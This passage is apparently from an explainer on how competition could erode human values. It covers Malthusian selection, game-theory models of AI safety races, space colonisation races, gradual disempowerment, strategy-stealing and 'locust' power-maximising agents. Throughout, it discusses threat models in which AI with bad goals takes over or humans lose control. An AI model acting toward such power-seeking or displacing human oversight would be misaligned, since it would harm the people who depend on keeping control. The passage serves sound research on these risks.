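3. Resources are scarce, so that one competitor's growth eventually comes at another's expense.
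4. Some of the things people value cost competitive strength.
5. Nothing stops the process.

If all five conditions hold, competitors that keep whatever puts them at a disadvantage lose out to those that drop it, until little or none of it remains.

Selection requires differences between competitors. If every food stall on a street closes on Sundays, none loses customers to another by closing. Bostrom asked whether a society could keep its members alike in this way by stopping new variants from appearing. Error-checking could make digital copies practically exact, and following Drexler, he noted that a designer could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that almost any random change would break it. But minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with others, and preventing that might mean banning all experimentation. Stopping new variants would also come too late, because some people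 today would already gladly give up their leisure to get ahead.

The second premise fails when winning one round does not make winning the next more likely. Carlsmith left games of pure chance out of his account of competition largely for this reason. The premise also fails when successors do not resemble their predecessors. Alexander discussed Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that a group that starts at 2 percent of the population and has eight children per couple, while everyone else has two, will make up half the population within three generations. But if four in five of those children leave the movement, each couple adds only 1.6 members to the next generation and the movement shrinks. Programs could pass on their goals more faithfully than parents do, so AI may fit this premise better than people do.

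Competition would not remove the things people value if those things helped competitors, or at least did not hold them back. Bostrom considered whether play and art might survive as advertisements. Only a healthy peacock can sustain a huge tail, and a person who jokes or dances well may be showing off a good brain or body. He doubted that this would protect much. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploaded minds would not need mates to reproduce. An auditor could also inspect an uploaded mind directly, just as a bank judges a borrower by account statements rather than by an expensive watch. Some extravagant displays are also worthless in themselves, such as rival chiefs destroying property in public. Nobody knows how many resources consciousness requires, or whether a capable mind could do without it, and the evidence from biology does not settle how much of what people value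 would survive hard competition.

A government could try to stop the process by taxing the most ruthless competitors or subsidizing gentler ones, but Bostrom pointed out that the government may itself be competing with others. If the policy lowers output, countries without it will grow faster, and selection will start again among countries. He concluded that only a singleton could keep evolution under control, though it might instead become a permanent tyranny. His conclusion is too strong if countries can live beside richer neighbors without losing anything they need, and whether they can depends on the third premise.

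### How much depends on scarcity

Suppose that one group devotes part of its effort to art, rest and looking after the weak, while another devotes everything to growth. The gentler group starts with 99 percent of all resources but grows more slowly. If the gap between their yearly growth rates is g, the ratio between their holdings changes by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. To fall from 99 percent to 1 percent, the slower group has to go from 99 times its rival's size to one ninety-ninth of it. That is a change by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801, so

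t = ln(9,801) / g ≈ 9.19 / g

The time is about 919 years with a gap of one percentage point and about 92 years with a gap of ten. The size of the starting majority makes little difference, because the time depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

The slower group's share collapses even if its holdings keep growing. The table assumes that the groups grow by 2 and 3 percent a year, compounded continuously, and that the slower one starts with 99 units.

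| Years | Slower group's share | Slower group's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 |
| 100 | 97% | about 730 |
| 300 | 83% | about 40,000 |
| 460 | 50% | about 980,000 |
| 919 | 1% | about 9.5 billion |

By the end, the slower group is a tiny minority but 96 million times as rich as when it began, so it can have more art than ever. If the total instead stays fixed at 100 units while the shares change in the same way, the slower group's 99 units shrink to 1. The faster group is no more ruthless and no better at growing than before, so scarcity alone accounts for the difference between prosperity and near extinction. The decline would also be hard to spot, since the slower group would still have about 97 of its 99 units after a century.

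Bostrom drew much the same distinction. An outcompeted group can lose what it has and die out, or it can survive with a shrinking share of the whole. He considered even this kind of survival a disaster, because the fast growers would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. His objection is to wasted opportunity, so someone who cares mainly that good lives continue may find such survival tolerable.

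If growth continued, resources would eventually run short. Bostrom observed that even people spreading in all directions at the speed of light could not keep pace with exponential growth. The volume within their reach would increase with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate after t years would be 3/t. That rate is 2 percent after 150 years and keeps falling. The slower group in the table could not keep growing as shown for even a fifth of the 919 years unless it found ways to do more with the same amount of matter.

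Even then, a limit on the total does not by itself take anything from the slower group. Much depends on who provides for new competitors. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, summarizes his point that if every new person or program can draw on a common pool, numbers will probably rise until resources run out. If parents had to support offspring from their own property, they would crowd only their own families. If the law also protected everyone's holdings, the slower group could keep its 99 units while its rivals divided the rest among more and more copies of themselves. Bostrom doubted that such protection would last against much more powerful neighbors, and it would not cover unclaimed resources in space, which the fastest would reach first. It also would not help people who own nothing and live on wages. If machines could replace them cheaply,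 their pay could fall to roughly what the machine costs, which might be less than they need to live.

### Other meanings of the image

Some people use "gray goo" for the AI-generated text that fills websites and search results, meaning that bland material multiplies until it crowds out everything else. Competition for clicks may well produce this, but their complaint is about the state of the internet, and readers who dislike it can still find or write something better. The competition analogy is about what the competitors have to become.

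The analogy is easy to confuse with the fear of an AI that pursues one arbitrary goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that turns everything within reach, people included, into paper clips. That outcome resembles Drexler's goo at least as closely as Alexander's economy does, since one worthless thing spreads everywhere. But the paper-clip machine is a singleton, meaning it has beaten its rivals and is free to pursue whatever goal it has. With a different goal, it could fill the same space with gardens. Agents in Alexander's economy may start out wanting gardens, but competition eliminates the ones that spend resources on them.

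Alexander treated runaway competition and a dominant AI with bad goals as separate ways for the future to go wrong, and preventing the first can lead to the second. A single dominant AI would end the competition that Bostrom feared, but the outcome would then depend on that AI's goals.

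## When do rivals give up things that all of them value?

Competitors in a negative-sum race can lose something they all value, because none of them gains by holding back alone. This can happen even if they are exactly alike, whereas selection requires differences between them, such as some being more ruthless than others.

Suppose two labs are competing to build advanced AI, with a prize worth 100 for the winner. Each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. If only one is fast, it wins 90 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of disaster. If both are fast, the odds are even again and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. In a disaster, neither lab gets the prize and each loses 100.

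If only one lab is fast, its expected gain from the prize is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 and its expected loss from a disaster is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which leaves 71. Its careful rival has an expected gain of 9 and the same expected loss, which leaves −1. The table gives a lab's expected payoff in every case, both when the loss from a disaster is 100 and when it is 400.

| The lab's choice | Disaster costs 100, rival careful | Disaster costs 100, rival fast | Disaster costs 400, rival careful | Disaster costs 400, rival fast |
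|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | −1 | 50 | −31 |
| Fast | 71 | 20 | 41 | −40 |

When the loss from a disaster is 100, each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful does not solve it, because a lab that trusts its rival to keep the promise gains 21 by breaking its own. The two distrustful countries in Gubrud's argument about nanotechnology faced a similar choice.

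If a lab would lose 400 in a disaster, being careful is its better choice whatever its rival does, so the labs need no agreement. Going fast adds 31 to a lab's expected prize but raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, so it is the better choice only when the loss from a disaster is below 310. The race is most wasteful just below that threshold. When a disaster would mean a loss of 300, both labs still go fast and each expects to lose 20 overall, so both would be better off if neither had entered the race. A lab that slowed down alone would expect to lose 21.

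### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of such a race in AI. Each of n teams has a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and each picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

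A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Since e measures how bad losing to a rival is relative to a disaster, it falls if the teams dislike one another less or fear disaster more.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth s × e more than watching a rival do so. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

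s = μ / (en)

and if μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
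| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the teams are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the strongest team chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

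Nobody knows what μ or e would be for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. But in the model, a race can end anywhere from complete safety to near-certain disaster, even though the teams are just as rational in every case.

### When the least careful rival sets the danger

In the example of the two labs, a lab that slows down alone halves the risk, from 20 percent to 10. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a case in which one player's restraint may not reduce the risk at all. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the loosest player, so a player that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up strength and gets no safety in return.

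Suppose two fast labs are only as dangerous as one, with a 10 percent chance of disaster in either case. With a disaster loss of 400, two fast labs now get 5 each instead of −40, while a careful lab facing a fast one still gets −31. A lab still does better by being careful if its rival is careful, getting 50 rather than 41, but it now does better by being fast if its rival is fast. Being careful is the better choice only if the lab is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be careful too. This race carries less risk than the original one, but the labs find it harder to get out of.

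In Polborn's model, all players end up equally reckless, even if some fear disaster much more than others. How much restraint the group can sustain depends on the player keenest to win. Polborn opens with the American atomic bomb project, where physicists worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the ocean. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of this. He later agreed to go on if the odds were below about three in a million. If every leader on both sides had kept to Compton's first view, competition would have given none of them a reason to take the risk. But in the model, a single leader who is willing to take it is enough to put pressure on the others to do the same.

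Players become much more reckless when a small advantage does more to decide who wins. In one of Polborn's examples, a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If a player who is 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time, the two accept a 6.7 percent chance of disaster, but if that player wins 95 percent of the time, they accept 42 percent. In the second case, if winning counts as 0.1 and disaster as -1, each player expects to lose 0.39, whereas with full safety each would expect to gain 0.05. No safer outcome is stable in either case. Complete recklessness by everyone is also always stable, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

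Adding players makes the race in Polborn's model safer. With five players instead of two, the 42 percent falls to 32 percent. Armstrong and colleagues mostly found the opposite. In their model only the winner's carelessness matters, and a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it has little reason to worry about the disaster it might cause. In Polborn's model a player can destroy everyone without winning, so its carelessness endangers it just as much in a large group, while a little extra strength is less likely to decide the contest. Whether a third or fourth AI company adds to the danger therefore depends partly on whether a losing company's AI could still cause a catastrophe.

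Players can also race for something they would be better off without, like the labs that each expect to lose 20. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms race to build AGI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### When a pause serves each country's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that each country would do best to carry on, whatever its rival did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing carries no such risk.

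A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Losing control costs both countries C, which can be greater than 1. If the rival is pausing, a country also prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here r is the risk of 15 percent, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and P is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The remaining term, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a burst of speed does less to settle who wins. A similar formula gives the cost at which a country would pause even while its rival raced. For two equally matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

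| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Even when the winner takes everything, two equal countries can keep to a joint pause out of self-interest if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably put the ratio far higher. But if the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint race is also stable, and each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

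The situation changes when one country is well ahead. Suppose that, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause while its rival races, and the rival prefers to race because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Because the weaker country prefers to race, an agreement would have to offer it more than safety.

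The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, but the result does not depend on it much. With a risk of 5 percent, the first threshold for equal countries rises from 1.6 to only about 2.9, partly because Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that takes less risk also gains less speed.

A more serious weakness is what they mean by a pause. In the formulas, two countries that both pause still go on to superintelligence, one of them still wins, and nothing goes wrong. This is closer to an agreement to be careful than to a ban. A moratorium that kept both countries from the prize for decades would be less attractive than the table suggests, at least to a country that expected to win. The model also leaves out third countries, and it ends as soon as one side succeeds, so a loser cannot build a dangerous AI later. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the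 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.)

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins by assuming a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, questioned whether the usual picture of an arms race applies to AI. In her example of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds alone takes 10 from its rival. Each country is better off building, whether or not the other builds. Now suppose that if either country builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everything is destroyed, in which case nobody takes anything from a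 rival and each country loses 10 plus whatever it spent on building. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 that both get if neither builds. If the rival builds, joining in is worth −6 and abstaining −10. Each country's best choice is therefore to do the same as the other.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to settle for a hare if the others might leave. With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody should build. The lower limit falls quickly as destruction becomes worse compared with winning. The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this limit as W / (W + D), where W is now the value of winning and D the harm from disaster. If disaster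 is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10 percent makes a mutual pause stable. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, because a country that trusts its rival to pause doesn't fear losing. That harm still matters to a country with doubts, because it makes misplaced trust more damaging.

Grace's 2023 essay for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, another person, Bob, might sprint anyway, and less carefully. Grace wrote that in AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", whereas in an ordinary arms race one side can at least come out ahead.

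The simplest models also leave out that people on the ice can talk to one another, and that one person's careful route can help the others. Grace tried a model in which half of one side's safety work also protects its rival. The rival puts everything into speed, and unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A side that puts everything into safety is certain to lose, but in this model that is still the better choice, because making the rival half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning without any safety. The result also assumes that the rival would usually do something good with its victory. Someone who expected the rival to impose permanent tyranny would get a different answer.

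Companies and governments do say they are racing, and they behave accordingly. Grace (2026) replied in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not show that racing is in their interest. Several cities might all hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses held treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste would not be evidence of what was inside.

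But players act on what they believe. If the two labs in the first example think they would each lose 100 in a disaster when they would really lose 400, both go fast and get −40 each, although each would have done better by being careful, whatever the other did. The race is then a mistake rather than a dilemma, but the labs are no safer. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about countries, and cite polls and statements by researchers as signs that people are coming to see losing control as more harmful.

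A mistake should be easier to correct than a dilemma, since good information may be enough. Grace points out that the world needs no treaty against eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Polborn's result limits this hope, because if any one player can cause the disaster, good information has to reach the player least worried about it, who may also be the hardest to persuade. The players' interests may also differ from everyone else's. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money.

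Beliefs about the rival matter as much as beliefs about the danger. In a stag hunt, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race too, which gives the rival a good reason to join in. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could start a race with China in this way. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, and that much of the talk of a race has been promoted by American technology companies. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

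Rendall and colleagues name three risks of an AI race. The first is that a country may race and still be overtaken. The second is war. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes and missiles, so both sides could go into a crisis expecting to win. Fear of a rival's lead could also prompt an attack, as in Gubrud's nanotechnology race. But leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, Rendall and colleagues argue. Such leaders are also likely to neglect the third risk, which is losing control of the AI. That would harm the winner along with everyone else.

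Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should try hard to stay ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this some support, since the leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger. But the model assigns capabilities at random, so no team has to race to get its lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American government might not choose to use its lead for safety.

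### The race to settle space

Competitors can also race for unclaimed resources and use up much of what they are racing for. Suppose that two civilizations can reach the same 100 stars. Traveling slowly uses up a tenth of each star's resources, and rushing uses up four tenths. If both travel slowly, each gets 50 stars and keeps the equivalent of 45. If only one rushes, it gets 90 stars and keeps the equivalent of 54, while the other gets 10 and keeps the equivalent of 9. If both rush, each keeps the equivalent of 30. As with the two labs, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with less than if they had agreed to travel slowly.

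In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) reached a harsher result through selection. In his model, colonists send "seeds", craft that can each start a new colony, to "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive takes possession. After enough generations, the only colonists at the frontier are descendants of those who moved outward fastest.

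A colony whose seeds produce ten successful new colonies on average could have launched them earlier, with fewer resources, or flown them faster and lost more on the way. Its line would still have survived, and it would have moved ahead of its rivals. Colonists can turn any surplus into speed this way, and those who keep a surplus fall behind. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) concluded that at the very front, the average colony leaves exactly one successor, however many seeds it launches. This is Malthusian competition again, except that speed uses up the surplus, rather than population growth. In his account, the colonists at the front devote few resources to luxuries and do not care what state they leave an oasis in.

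Hanson compared the frontier to a "wildfire" that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists want only what they can use quickly, so they pass over resources that take a long time to develop. In this respect they are less thorough than gray goo, and slower settlers might later use what remains. The selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances. If settlers could cross very long distances in one step, there would be few generations, and competition might favor other strategies.

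Hanson claimed only that his assumptions had at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of humanity's descendants. If they do fit, any agreement to go slowly has a deadline. While the civilization at the center is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped ships to overtake anyone who breaks the agreement. Once its progress slows, colonists with a long enough head start are out of reach, because nothing sent after them can travel faster than light.

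## Can good values lose even when nobody wants a wasteful race?

Two civilizations that rush to settle space both regret the waste, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make it easier for them to agree to slow down. But competition can also hurt good values when there is no waste that everyone regrets. For example, five companies that share a lake and want the fish to last can agree to limit their catch. But if a sixth company wants to catch every fish as fast as possible and does not mind an empty lake, it will take whatever the others leave. Carlsmith considers this the harder problem because an agreement among those who want to cooperate does not solve it.

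### Workers, values and the things valued

People could lose their place as workers without their values losing. Carlsmith expects that machines will eventually do almost every job more efficiently than any human. Some people think everyone will still want human priests and poets, but those jobs would require customers with the money to pay for them. He does not think a good future depends on human workers staying competitive, because labor is separate from the values that direct it, and both are separate from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. This arrangement can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and they can't fight.

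Today one person often fills all three roles, working toward their own goals for their own benefit. Advanced AI could separate these roles. Each person might have an AI assistant that earns money and fights off threats as well as anyone else's, then gives its owner the money to spend. Carlsmith finds this picture strange in many ways, but it shows how human values could stay competitive even after human labor no longer is.

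Having to make an AI serve human values may put its developers at a disadvantage. For example, goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so an AI that maximizes clicks may be easier to build. Researchers call this disadvantage an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes that engineers have eliminated it, and asks whether some values would still, by their nature, put their holders at a disadvantage.

### Why institutions serve people now

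People might stop directing AI even if it is obedient. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do the work, so they benefit from looking after them, as Dafoe also argued. The need for workers is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

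In the United States, pay for labor has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Most households can buy things because they are paid to work. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would serve whoever had it. Carlsmith made a similar point to a listener who thought that markets reward goodness. He said that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them, and would serve two unconscious machines that wanted staples and paper clips as well as they serve people.

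A company that insists on human approval for every important decision may lose to one that lets its AI decide, so each company has a reason to hand over a little more control. The economy as a whole can then drift away from what people want, even if no AI rebels and every system does what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens than governments that tax wages, so they can more easily ignore what citizens want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. The comparison with oil is inconclusive, though. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but Norwegians still did the work of running the country.

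An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has also limited how much harm it can do. If AI systems could write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, an ideology might outlive the people it destroyed.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, since people would come to depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Owning shares in the AI companies may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

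In the milder outcome, people grow richer but decide less and less. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is wealthy.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the direction of these pressures better than their strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence, when voters who were losing their jobs might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape laws and opinions, as tobacco companies did for decades. Much depends on whether people object while their votes and labor still give them influence.

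### Copying a rival's strategy

Suppose people keep control of 99 percent of the world's resources through AI systems that serve them faithfully, and an AI with worthless goals controls the other 1 percent. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as that AI, and each group could compete as the AI does. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people as a whole should still have 99 percent.

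This reasoning needs a premise that Paul Christiano named in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The premise is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence. That influence also has to be flexible, like money, because people do not yet know what they will want to do with it.

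The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In tic-tac-toe, the second player cannot have a plan that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same plan. The assumption is therefore that an equally good plan is available from the start, not that one side can watch a rival and imitate it. Imitation may come too late, as it would for a country that copied a surprise attack after the bombs had landed.

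If the assumption holds, generous competitors can keep up with ruthless ones by postponing their generosity. A group that earns 3 percent a year on its holdings and spends a third of this on art and rest will see those holdings grow about 20-fold in 150 years. If it reinvests everything, they grow about 84-fold, and it can start spending then without having fallen behind. Carlsmith gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with a machine whose goal is to make paper clips. The two can behave identically until the end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the machine makes paper clips.

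Waiting leaves several generations without the art, and if the competition never lets up, the spending never happens.

Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have established it. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, objected in the comments that an AI that defers to its owner may inherit the owner's mistakes. An owner who does not see why some resource matters will not ask for it, but an AI that plans for itself does not have this problem. Christiano replied that the owner's instruction would be more like asking the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of it than like telling it to "Start a car company." The AI could then do the strategic thinking, but the owner would have to trust it with decisions they may be unable to judge. Christiano also worried that people might give their resources to a badly designed AI because it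 seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Strategies that good agents cannot copy

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a locust-like agent, which values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A machine that wants paper clips has a reason to conserve resources, because it needs material to make them from. Locust-like agents that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some other purpose could match that speed only by destroying the galaxy too.

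An agent that wants the waste itself has no reason to give it up in a bargain. In the earlier example of two civilizations and 100 stars, if both rush, each burns the equivalent of 20 stars and ends up with 30. If both travel slowly, each burns 5 and ends up with 45. Suppose one of them wants only to burn as much as possible. It would refuse a treaty to slow down, because its rival would go from 30 to 45 while its own burning would fall from 20 to 5. If the rival slows down anyway to set a good example, the rival ends up with 9.

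The two sides could still agree on a border, since locusts can burn their own half without fighting. But once they finished, they would want the other half, so the treaty would last only as long as the border could withstand an attack. An arms treaty would be no easier, because locusts enjoy building weapons.

Less exotic rivals can have advantages too, because some will lie, steal and break promises when a decent competitor won't. The winning method may even be something terrible, such as forced labor or tyranny, and a good agent that adopts it loses much of what it was competing for. Optimists point out that free societies have done well against dictatorships, but Carlsmith thinks that about a hundred years of history covers only a small sample of the possible political systems.

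An agent that cares about human beings also has to keep them alive, so a rival could threaten to release a plague that would kill people but leave software unharmed. Software has weaknesses too, since it depends on power stations and chip factories, which people lived without for most of their history.

Careful thinking takes time, so an agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can act sooner than one that does, even if the answer would horrify it. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* gave the example of a race to launch space probes, which would favor whoever reflected least before launching.

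The same discussion raised a danger that holding a large majority of resources would not remove. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread outward and destroy whatever it reached. One commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a sufficiently advanced agent could trigger it. If so, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything unless somebody could stop it.

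### Can agents keep their successors' values fixed?

Saving now and spending later works only if whoever spends the savings still wants what the saver wanted. Many people who work on AI alignment expect that advanced AI will meet this condition, because software can be copied exactly and a capable enough AI should be able to design successors that share its goals. Competition would then stop changing anyone's values, and the mixture of values at that point would shape the rest of the future.

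Skeptics reply that an AI has to improve itself as well as copy itself. When it designs a better mind, it has to make sure that the new mind shares its values. An agent that will accept any powerful successor can skip most of this checking and experiment more boldly. As a loose historical parallel, several countries founded colonies that later broke away but still spread the founders' languages and customs across the world. Complete indifference would not win either, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not really passed anything on. Competition would favor some intermediate amount of care, which could leave values drifting for a very long time.

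How far the careful side falls behind depends on whether the checking delays it once or in every generation. Suppose each new generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If the careful side loses one generation's time working out how to pass on its goals, and never has to do so again, it stays behind by a factor of two. If the checking makes every generation take 10 percent longer, it is behind by a factor of two after ten of its own generations and about a thousand after a hundred. In that case, it loses for the same reason as the slower RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes.

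There is a good case that checking a successor's goals would take few resources. A civilization able to take stars apart could check each successor ten times with a trivial share of its energy, and it would lose far more if a successor turned against it. An AI that had solved the problem once could also reuse most of the solution. But the minds being checked would become more capable along with the minds checking them. A superintelligence could probably verify the goals of a human-level mind in minutes, but nobody knows how long it would need for another superintelligence. Even if an efficient method were eventually found, competition might have changed the mixture of values before then.

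This kind of drift favors agents that are not much attached to any particular goal. It gives bad goals no special advantage over good ones, because a machine devoted to paper clips would be at the same disadvantage as one devoted to human happiness.

### How likely are locusts to win?

Carlsmith conceded that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search through every possible set of values for one that beats goodness, and it would be astonishing if none did. Real competition involves far fewer sets of values, and a bad agent may have scruples or vulnerable dependents of its own. There is also no single scale of competitiveness on which locusts must rank highest, because the winner can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

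As far as anyone knows, no fully locust-like agent exists. An audience member suggested that the first ones would be only partly locust-like, and Carlsmith answered that competition would still push agents toward becoming more so. An agent that comes to want power for its own sake may pursue it more steadily than one that wants it for something else. He also began to regret the word "locust", which makes these agents sound like pests, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be fairer.

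Even a few extreme agents could affect the outcome. *Should we expect the future to be good* uses a model of how groups grow and shrink within a population to examine an earlier optimistic argument by Christiano. Under some assumptions the model supports his optimism, but adding fanatics removes the guarantee of a good result. The paper also notes that two groups with the same number of followers can differ greatly in influence.

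Defensive advantage, meaning that resources are much easier to hold than to take by force, would limit the damage. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 percent likely that this condition holds in space. Distances are enormous and travel takes a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a star first could devote a small fraction of its resources to defense and be safe from anyone not willing to commit far more. The commenter estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. That figure matches the chance that the condition fails, because the estimate in effect counts almost everything as lost in that case and almost nothing otherwise. The commenter acknowledged a major counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, which would make them hard to defend.

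Defense protects only what somebody already holds, so locusts could still reach everything else first. How much they would gain depends on how much faster they are. If two civilizations start expanding at the same moment from D light-years apart, and one is slower by a fraction p, the slower one can expand only about D/p light-years before the faster one surrounds it. The table assumes that they start 10 light-years apart, each keeps every star it reaches first, and neither can go beyond 10 billion light-years. It ignores the expansion of space during travel.

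| How much slower | Farthest the slower side can get | Slower side's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 10 billion light-years | about 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 10 billion light-years | about 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion light-years | about 13% |
| One part in a million | 10 million light-years | about one eight-billionth |
| 1 percent | about 1,000 light-years | practically nothing |

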